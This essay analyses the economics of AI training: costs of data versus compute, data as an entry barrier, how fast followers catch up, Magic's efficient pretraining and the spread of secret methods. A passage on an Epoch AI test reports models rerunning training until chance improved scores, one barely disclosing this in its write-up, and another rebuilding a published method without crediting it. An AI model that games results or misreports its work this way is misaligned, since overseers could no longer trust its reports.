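A data-efficient method can save a developer at most 9 percent of the total cost, which is the share spent on data. Compute makes up 70 percent, so if the method also triples compute, the developer pays 2.31 times as much as before, even with no spending on data. The method saves money only if it raises compute by less than 9/70, or about 13 percent.

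The two rows for the final run assume that this run uses a tenth of all compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. Tripling only the final run's compute would raise the total by 5 percent, which a developer might accept if the data were hard to get. But the developer would probably also need some trial runs with the new method, so the total would be between 105 and 231.

The answer also changes if data takes a larger share of the budget. With staff still at 20 percent, tripling all compute pays off once data exceeds about 55 percent of the original budget. No general language model developer seems to be close to that share, but a company that has to collect its data with robots or in a laboratory could be.

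Post-training is a more promising place to substitute compute for data. Suppose each task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in compute to train on. If a developer could learn as much from half the tasks by making twice as many attempts at each, it would halve its data bill without spending more on compute, saving 15 percent overall. If tasks cost $200 each, it would save only 4 percent.

All these calculations apply only if the developer can buy the data it needs. If the data doesn't exist or its owner won't sell, a method that doesn't need it could be worth using however much compute it takes.

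### When data keeps newcomers out

The economist George Stigler defined a barrier to entry as a cost that newcomers have to pay and established firms don't. Public text clearly doesn't fit this definition, and expert-written data doesn't quite fit it either, because established developers pay for it too. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor, which sells training data, even plans to open an office in Asia and win Chinese model developers as customers.

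A dataset costs the same however few customers a developer has. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments is more than three times what MiniMax spent on everything in the first nine months of 2025. Established developers also get some data from serving their users. Barber and Denain mention the coding company Cursor, which can turn its users' activity into training tasks. A rich developer can also pay four to five times the normal price for exclusivity, which keeps the material from everyone else.

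Economic research on older kinds of data gives reasons to doubt both that data must keep developers out and that firms will share it. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out that any number of firms can use the same data at once without using it up. Society therefore gains when firms share data, but a firm that fears being replaced by a rival may hoard its own.

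Patrick Bajari and colleagues studied Amazon's sales forecasts and found that a longer history for a product improved its forecasts, with diminishing returns, while adding more products did little. By analogy, an incumbent's lead in general text should matter less as everyone's collections grow. This is an inference from retail forecasting to language models, though the small exponents in the scaling law also suggest it.

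Robotics is different because the internet holds no decades-long record of robot movements. Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A newcomer collecting at that rate would need about six months to match the 270,000 hours. If data efficiency improved tenfold, it could collect enough for the same benefit in less than three weeks. The incumbent could use the improvement too and would still have more data, but the newcomer would reach a usable product much sooner.

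In biology, data can be extremely expensive to produce and still be free for any developer to use. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 protein structures that scientists worked out by experiment, at a typical cost of perhaps $100,000 each, so replacing the collection would cost over $20 billion. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it, and academic groups and small companies have since trained open rivals. Drug companies own many more structures that they don't publish, and outsiders can't train on those however much compute they have.

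Private business data may be the strongest barrier. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, reported in June 2026 that the best available models scored about 50 percent on document-analysis tasks that its own investors found trivial. Even with instructions from its experts, the models scored below 80 percent, apparently because the experts couldn't put all of their judgement into words. A developer would have trouble teaching a model that judgement without examples of it.

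An analyst quoted in Futurum's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* makes a similar argument about Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships. The analyst argues that the data behind Salesforce's Koa model protects the company from rivals better than the model does. Greater data efficiency wouldn't give rivals that data, but it might let them get by with the records of a few willing customers.

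### Suppliers and owners of data

Companies that sell expert data have the most obvious reason to worry. About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and about two-thirds of its revenue reportedly goes to its contractors. If those developers needed a tenth as many examples and bought nothing else, Mercor would lose most of its income, and many lawyers, doctors and researchers would lose a side job.

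But developers could respond by buying data for more skills. If a model could learn an obscure procedure, such as a certain kind of tax return, from 50 examples instead of 5,000, it would become worth teaching it thousands of them. Whether total spending rose or fell would depend on how many such skills customers would pay for, which nobody knows yet. Mercor is already looking for customers elsewhere. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), expects companies of all kinds to train their own versions of open models. Foody has an interest in saying so, but investors have just put $750 million into Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion.

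Publishers would probably lose bargaining power over their archives, because a developer that needs fewer books can more easily do without any publisher that asks too much. They would keep more power over current news, since a model can't infer new events from old text, however well it learns. Courts matter more than either effect, because a publisher can charge for training only where the law or a locked website stops developers from taking the text for free.

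The effect of data efficiency on owners of small private datasets depends on how many others own similar data. Suppose a developer needs 20,000 scans of a rare disease to train a useful model, and no hospital has more than 2,000. The developer must make deals with at least ten hospitals, any of which can delay the project. If 2,000 scans become enough, a single hospital can supply them all, and each of its scans is worth much more to the developer than before. But if ten hospitals each have 2,000 scans, they will compete to make the sale, and the price may collapse. A hospital with the only collection could charge almost as much as the finished model is worth.

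## Whether leaders or followers gain more from cheaper training

When a new method makes training cheaper, a small developer can build something it couldn't afford before. The largest developers can use the same method, and they have usually responded by training better models rather than by spending less. Today's capabilities can therefore spread widely without anyone catching up with the leaders.

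### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect means that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect means that a given budget buys better performance over time. Both terms come from a 2020 paper on data efficiency by Tucker and colleagues, and Pilz and colleagues adapted them to compute.

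They write performance as a function of money:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h turns dollars into FLOP and depends on the price of chips, while f_a turns FLOP into performance and depends on training methods. Both improve over time. The cost of training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

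Suppose a frontier developer, a medium-sized company and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and none of them can yet train a model with some new capability. As training gets cheaper, the frontier developer becomes able to train one first, then the company, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the frontier developer has moved on to capabilities that the other two don't have.

Better training methods don't change how developers rank in effective compute, because they multiply the compute each developer already has. Effective compute is the FLOP a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen starting date. If one developer has ten times another's compute and a published method triples the efficiency of both, the first still has ten times as much effective compute.

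### When the lead shrinks or grows

The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute can hardly do better. Pilz and colleagues also mention a voice-controlled device that only has to understand a fixed set of commands. Once the leader's model does that reliably, cheaper training helps only the developers that are still behind.

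Even then, the leader may keep its customers. It may have built its model into software that people already use, or early profits may have let it grow large enough to undercut everyone else. In other markets, small differences in model quality are worth a lot. A trading firm with a slightly better model can take most of the profit, and a slightly better model can help a lawyer win a case, since the lawyer only has to beat the one on the other side.

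The assumption that every developer has the same methods is doubtful. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and they probably pay less to use them than outsiders pay to rent them.

A small developer might still invent better methods than its richer rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives one reason to expect this, which is that a small training run wastes less money if it fails, so a developer with little compute can take more risks. But testing ideas also takes compute, and leaders can run many more experiments. They also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research.

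Some methods also work better in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. In that case, publishing the method would widen the gap in effective compute between developers with large training runs and those with small ones, even though all of them could read about it.

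Leaders have also increased their spending faster than everyone else. AI companies' compute investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, and most of the growth came from the largest investors.

### The argument for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They claim that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies whose spending grows exponentially faster will end up with little advantage. Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems* describes their simulation, in which one developer's compute budget grows about 3.6-fold a year while another always trains with $1,000. The gap between the two developers' models peaks after roughly five years and then steadily narrows.

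The scaling law shows how this can happen. When a developer splits its compute well, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where C is effective compute. The size penalty A/N^α therefore falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the data penalty falls at the same rate. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the exponent is about −0.15. If the leader has r times the follower's effective compute, the difference between their losses is

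gap = k × C^(−0.15) × (1 − r^(−0.15))

where C is now the follower's effective compute and k is a constant. Suppose r stays at 10. Every time shared methods triple the efficiency of both developers, the gap in loss shrinks by about 15 percent, because C has tripled and the expression in brackets hasn't changed.

If the leader's spending grows faster, r rises and the gap widens at first. But the expression in brackets cannot exceed 1, while C^(−0.15) keeps falling, so the gap eventually narrows. If both developers start with the same budget and efficiency triples every year, the gap given by this formula peaks after about four years, close to the five in the simulation. This result depends on the follower's efficiency continuing to improve, because the gap would never narrow if C stopped growing.

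The two papers mostly agree that a follower with a tenth of the compute stays the same number of months behind, while the difference in loss gets smaller. They disagree about how much a small difference in loss matters.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that a small reduction in pretraining loss can make a model much more capable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's pretraining losses in November, partly to support a proposal for common limits on them. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on unseen code from OpenAI, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. This is a drop in perplexity from about 2.5 to 2.1, which means the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens to choosing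 among 2.1.

Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think that differences in loss capture important differences in capability, and also look at how benchmark scores have changed over time. But the mathematical results came after the loss had fallen by only 0.15. A leader's advantage in loss could shrink while it remains the only developer whose model can do something valuable. Convergence seems much more likely on tasks with a ceiling, such as summarising an email, than in research.

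Loss also doesn't measure what a developer does with compute after pretraining. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the convergence argument to inference, which means running a finished model. Letting a model work longer on one task usually helps over a wide range, then helps less and less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task models can complete, and extra inference has sharply diminishing returns on that measure too. But a leader with ten times the compute can instead run ten times as many copies of a model on ten times as many tasks.

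### Which data savings help followers

A learning method that halves both the tokens and the compute needed to reach a given loss works like any other efficiency improvement. If everyone has it, followers can reach today's frontier sooner, but the leader stays as many months ahead as before.

Methods that save data by using more compute favour the leader, both because they are expensive and because the leader runs out of text first. When a developer splits its compute optimally between model size and training data, the amount of text it needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a leader with 100 times a follower's compute needs about ten times as much text. Without a way round the shortage, the leader would gain less and less from buying more chips and its performance would approach a ceiling, while the follower would still have plenty of unused text.

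A leader that has run out of fresh text can still use extra chips to build a better model, by training ensembles and making hundreds of passes over the same data. A follower can use these methods too, but until it runs out of text, it gains more from a larger ordinary training run than from an ensemble. These methods could therefore preserve a lead that a shortage of text would otherwise erode.

Better public data favours followers most, because it is free and may help small models more than large ones. Private data favours its owner, who may not be the leader in compute.

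The order in which developers get a method can matter as much as the kind of method. If a small company invents a very efficient learning method and keeps it secret, it can gain on the leaders until they find something similar. If a leader does the same, its advantage in methods multiplies its advantage in chips.

### How long catching up takes

A follower needs enough effective compute to match what the leader has today. If the leader now has G times as much, efficiency improves e times a year and the follower's own compute grows c times a year, the wait in years is

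t = log G / log(e × c)

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year and a follower has a tenth of what it needs to match today's frontier. With fixed compute, the follower reaches that level after 2.1 years. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, it takes about 11 months.

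| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with fixed compute | Wait if the follower's compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 13 months |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 7 to 8 months |

After 11 months the follower matches the leader's current capability, but the leader's compute has probably grown too. If it also grew fourfold a year, the leader still has ten times the follower's compute, and the follower stays 11 months behind. If the compute gap widened to a hundredfold, the lag would double to about 22 months. Even a very large difference in spending therefore delays the follower by a fairly short time, as long as methods improve quickly and everyone has access to them.

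### The measured lag

Open-weight models trailed by four months in 2026, which looks surprisingly short in this light. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier comparison found a gap of three months and 7 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

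If effective compute grows 12-fold a year (3-fold from efficiency and 4-fold from more compute), a four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute. The actual difference in compute is much larger. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, although they aren't the strongest Chinese developers. Something else must make up the remaining factor of about four.

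Training on a stronger model's answers could account for much of it, since Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this improves compute efficiency several-fold. Another part may come from the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers can't see. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. A nine-month lag corresponds to a more than sixfold gap in effective compute, which leaves much less to explain.

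The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's comparable model, o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Learning to train reasoning models gave an unusually large gain in efficiency, so followers may not repeat that success with an ordinary improvement.

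Open models also lag further behind in finding and exploiting software flaws. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer figure, from October, of six to seven months.

All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, so they can mislead readers about how much better the best closed model is now. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) points out that Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

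Release dates can understate a leader's advantage, because a leader can use a model internally for months before selling it. The losses OpenAI has published include one for an internal model that is better than anything it has released. Benchmarks also test one model on one problem at a time, so they don't measure the leader's ability to run far more copies. But for a customer who only needs GPT-5.4's level of capability, the lag is already zero, and the open model may well be cheaper.

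The lag may not stay short. Epoch AI thinks it has been roughly constant because the compute gap has been too. It expects American data centre construction and limits on chip exports to China to widen the compute gap over the next few years. Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing.

### What Magic achieved for half a million dollars

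The best evidence that a small developer can gain on larger ones comes from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. In September 2026 its pretraining run matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model (the model before any post-training) with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. If efficiency triples each year, a gain that large would normally take about three and a half years.

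Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares models by bits per byte, which is pretraining loss adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens. Magic's model and V4-Pro both scored 0.202 on private code. Magic's model did slightly worse than V4-Pro on recent research papers (0.407 against 0.404) and better on worked solutions to mathematics problems (0.647 against 0.678).

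Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million. It beat every open base model on these tests. Magic estimates that training a model this good with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million.

Magic doesn't report its token count, but its run almost certainly used far less text than DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens. With that much text, 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP could train only about 0.8 billion active parameters, which is implausibly few for a company that trains trillion-parameter models. So Magic's run appears to have used both less data and less compute.

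The improvement came from tens of changes to the network, the optimizer, the training objective and the choice of data. Magic tested each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and kept it only if the trend suggested it would help at full scale. Many tricks that improved tiny models did nothing for large ones, which is a reason for caution about the Slowrun records and shows why developing a good recipe costs more than the final run.

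Magic lists three earlier full-scale models, which together took 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 41 times the compute of the half-million-dollar run and would cost roughly $16 million to $20 million at the prices Magic gives for its latest runs. Adding the newest models brings the total to about 86 percent of the compute in V4-Pro's pretraining. These figures exclude smaller trials and salaries. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out its experiments, so comparing the final runs isn't unfair. But someone starting from scratch with $0.5 million couldn't repeat what Magic did.

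The size of the saving also depends on the subject. Compared with V4-Pro, Magic's recipe was 120 times as efficient on computer science papers but 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers. Magic chose its data to suit coding and AI research, and gave less weight to facts about well-known people, local news and sport. A company that wanted a general assistant would have to give some of that material more weight.

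Magic's advantage also appears smaller against newer rivals. Its training recipe was 31 times as efficient on code as the one for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Magic notes that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as K2, which would reduce its advantage over them to between 9 and 12 times. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on base models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

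Two models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in how well they perform tasks, which is what customers pay for. Magic gave both its models brief reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 unpublished competition math problems. The model that had matched V4-Pro's loss solved 31 percent, while V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had post-trained for much longer, solved 65 percent. Magic's larger model solved 72 percent with only a sixth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. GPT-6 Astra solved all 400.

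For now, the methods favour Magic because it has described them only in general terms. If a leader learned them or found equivalents, it could apply them with hundreds of times as much compute, and the performance effect would then favour the leader. Even so, a small team has surpassed DeepSeek in pretraining for a few million dollars per run, which few people would have predicted from spending alone.

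### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's pretraining has also improved unusually fast in 2026, which points the other way. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models that the company had published. The losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR, where Cotra and Denain work, now gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

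At the faster rate, a loss of 0.9 falls by about 0.12, or 13 percent, in nine months. For comparison, Magic had to raise compute 145-fold with its latest recipe to reduce its loss on private code by 13 percent. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different code and different units, but it suggests that OpenAI's effective compute has grown far more than 12-fold in a year.

If leaders can keep that up, followers will fall further behind. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. OpenAI's president, Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. The company also had spare compute by then, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick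 succession.

The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Growing 12-fold a year for two years gives a 144-fold increase, almost exactly what Magic needed for a similar improvement. Both figures are rough, so the match is partly luck, but the jump doesn't require a permanently faster pace. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

Loss does look strangely flat in the earlier period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Part of this could be due to how loss was measured. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and if the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has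 also suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.

But the main reason is probably that OpenAI was improving its models in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss because it happens afterwards.

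This may also be why neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a sudden acceleration in 2026. In a note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. OpenAI's models got better at this while their pretraining loss hardly moved, and the balance later changed. A benchmark score reflects both pretraining and the use of additional output, so it can rise steadily while each improves in bursts. The measured lag of open models could therefore stay at a few months for some time even if their developers were falling behind in pretraining.

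Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is smaller because its earlier progress was steadier. If two leaders sped up at the same time, a backlog at OpenAI can't fully explain it, though both companies were also adding chips quickly.

For followers, the source of OpenAI's progress matters more than its speed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the models' loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. If larger runs explain most of the drop in loss, a follower can expect to reach the same loss once chips get cheap enough. If secret methods explain most of it, the follower also has to learn or rediscover those methods.

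## How training methods reach other developers

A developer that learns another developer's training method doesn't have to pay to invent it. The method's effect on competition therefore depends largely on how long its inventor keeps it private.

The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how long secrecy delays a follower. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, methods improve threefold a year, and both developers' compute grows fourfold a year. If the follower learns every method immediately, it reaches the leader's current level in 11 months. If every method stays private for a year, the leader has 30 times the follower's effective compute, and the follower needs 16 months. A year of secrecy adds only about five months because the follower's compute keeps growing. If the follower couldn't get more chips, the same secrecy would delay it by a full year.

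One large discovery can give a developer a bigger advantage than that. Magic's recipe matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. If only the leader had this advantage, followers would need about 19 months of ordinary progress to match it.

### Papers, people and products

Publication has spread more methods than any other route that outsiders can trace. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. The true share of borrowed methods is probably higher, since developers tend to cite their own work. But the catalogue can't include unpublished methods, and leading companies now publish less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers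 on generative AI for six months.

People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which approaches failed. This can save their new employer a lot of compute. Informal conversations convey less detail, but a hint that a rival has succeeded with an approach may be enough for a developer to restart work on it.

How much one departing engineer can reveal depends on whether the secret is a single idea or many small improvements. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. It would take about 21 of the 1.2-times improvements to make up a fiftyfold gain, and an engineer who left knowing half of them would take a sevenfold gain to the next employer. If the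 fiftyfold gain came from a single idea, the engineer could pass on all of it in one conversation.

A released product can also help reveal a method, if only by proving that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. Rivals put far more effort into an approach when they know it works.

### How fast developers copied AlphaFold 2 and o1

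DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, at a competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, including attention (a way for a network to weigh how much each part of its input matters to the other parts) and a component that handles positions in space. It didn't know the exact architecture or training techniques, which DeepMind published in July 2021, on the same day RoseTTAFold came out.

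RoseTTAFold was a good copy of AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. Epoch AI estimated from the published graphs that it scored about 80 percent on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute, which may explain some of the difference. The protein structures the academics needed were also public, an advantage that developers trying to catch up in language models might lack.

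Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own preview in November and R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, though this is hearsay. These gaps understate OpenAI's lead, because it had presumably developed o1 some time before announcing it.

A data-efficient pretraining method would probably stay private longer than either of these. Anyone who used o1 could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered, so rivals knew where to look. But a chatbot's answers don't reveal whether it learned from 30 trillion tokens or 3 trillion, and a rival could attribute its quality to better data, more chips or longer post-training. Unusually low spending might be a clue, but a leader that used the method to train better models wouldn't necessarily spend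 less.

### Why copying doesn't close a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI accepts that methods spread quickly but doubts that this can make up for having a tenth of the compute, mainly because methods spread in both directions. Leaders read followers' papers and can inspect their open models. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, and from universities with few chips to companies with many. If both sides gain equally from a method, the tenfold gap remains.

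Followers probably gain more than leaders from each exchange of methods, because leaders run more experiments and have more to share. But copying can at best give a follower methods as good as the leader's. To get ahead, the follower would need better methods and would have to stop the leader from copying them.

Copying also takes time and money. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it nearly doubles in those three months. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what other developers have found.

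Economists have measured similar effects in other industries. One paper that Epoch AI cites found that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. That is a large benefit for a firm that spent nothing extra, but market value doesn't translate into compute, so we can infer little from this about the size of the effect in AI.

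Such easy copying would also weaken the incentive to do research. A leading developer that expected others to copy every method within weeks might spend less on finding new ones, and followers would then have less to copy.

### How much compute a new method takes to find

If inventing methods takes a lot of compute, governments could slow invention by limiting chips. To test whether it does, Barnett estimated how much compute the original research behind each of the 36 improvements used. For each paper, Barnett added up the compute of every model the researchers reported training and noted how fast their hardware was.

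The amounts of compute are mostly small. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the price Magic paid for its half-million-dollar run, that much compute would cost around $130. The researchers' eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no training compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of the nine needed a lot of hardware for brief tests, because they spread work over hundreds of chips.

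Barnett then asked which improvements a legal limit would have prevented. About half would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which was about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. About half would also have been possible if each developer were limited to eight H100s. One track of the Slowrun competition uses eight H100s, so a lot of the public work on data efficiency could continue under that limit.

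However, among projects that used a significant amount of training compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware they used grew about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, a typical project will use around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a limit in that range might slow research. But researchers with plenty of chips tend to use them, so these figures don't show how much compute the ideas required.

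The estimates have errors in both directions. They leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method helps large models, and all secret methods. But researchers under a strict limit would stop bad experiments sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods much, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

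Josephson disagrees about how much a limit would matter, because the improvements aren't equally valuable. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models and tested several methods on a model with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help models of any size were together equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much compute. The transformer and its variants are equivalent to using 10 to 50 times as much, but mainly in large models. Josephson estimates that methods that mainly help large models account for perhaps 99 percent of the gains so far, and expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of more of them.

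That 99 percent comes almost entirely from one invention, the transformer, which took so little compute to develop that Google's researchers would have stayed far below either of Barnett's limits. They couldn't have learned on eight old chips how much better the transformer gets with size, and other developers spent years and a great deal of compute finding that out. Davidson has argued that researchers can often predict such improvements from a series of small experiments. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at a leading company now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

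A limit on compute would therefore do more to stop developers from confirming ideas than from having them. A developer that can't run large tests has no good way to tell whether a trick that improves tiny models will also help large ones. To stop people from having the ideas as well, a government would have to control individual servers, including those in university departments.

### Whether AI can rediscover a method

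Keeping a training method secret would give a developer less advantage if a trailing competitor could have an AI model rediscover it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of this at Epoch AI. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. Each had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

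Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol achieved 35 percent on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques it had access to. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up.

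Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but abandoned the attempt after several poor results. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it also failed to match the original. A full description of the method wasn't enough for these models to make it work, which suggests that an experienced employee's practical knowledge is still valuable.

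The test covered only one technique, and developers have released stronger models since. Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse, so models may soon be able to rediscover such techniques. That would probably help followers only if they could use models as good as the leader's own.

For now, AI seems to be helping the leading developers invent new methods. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in research. If this doubled the pace at which a leader's methods improved, from threefold to ninefold a year, while followers stayed at threefold, the gap in effective compute would triple every year even if no one added chips.

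### Secrecy as a policy

Some people want to slow the spread of training methods. The case for this is strongest for methods that cut compute as well as data, because those could put dangerous capabilities within reach of many more groups. Keeping ensemble methods secret would achieve much less, since few groups could afford the compute they require.

A method is harder to protect than a model. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a company can protect them by limiting how much data leaves its computers and watching for large transfers. A method may fit into a few lines of code or someone's memory. In 2024, US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of taking confidential AI files by pasting their contents into a notes app, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. A company can tell fewer people about each method, but the staff who train its models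 need to know most of the methods, and researchers who can't discuss their work will make slower progress.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal data that Anthropic let METR examine. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. The removal is more serious because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

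In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also mentioned that Amodei wants a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Legislators would find it hard to set such a limit, or tell whether a company was obeying it, without the sort of evidence Anthropic withheld.

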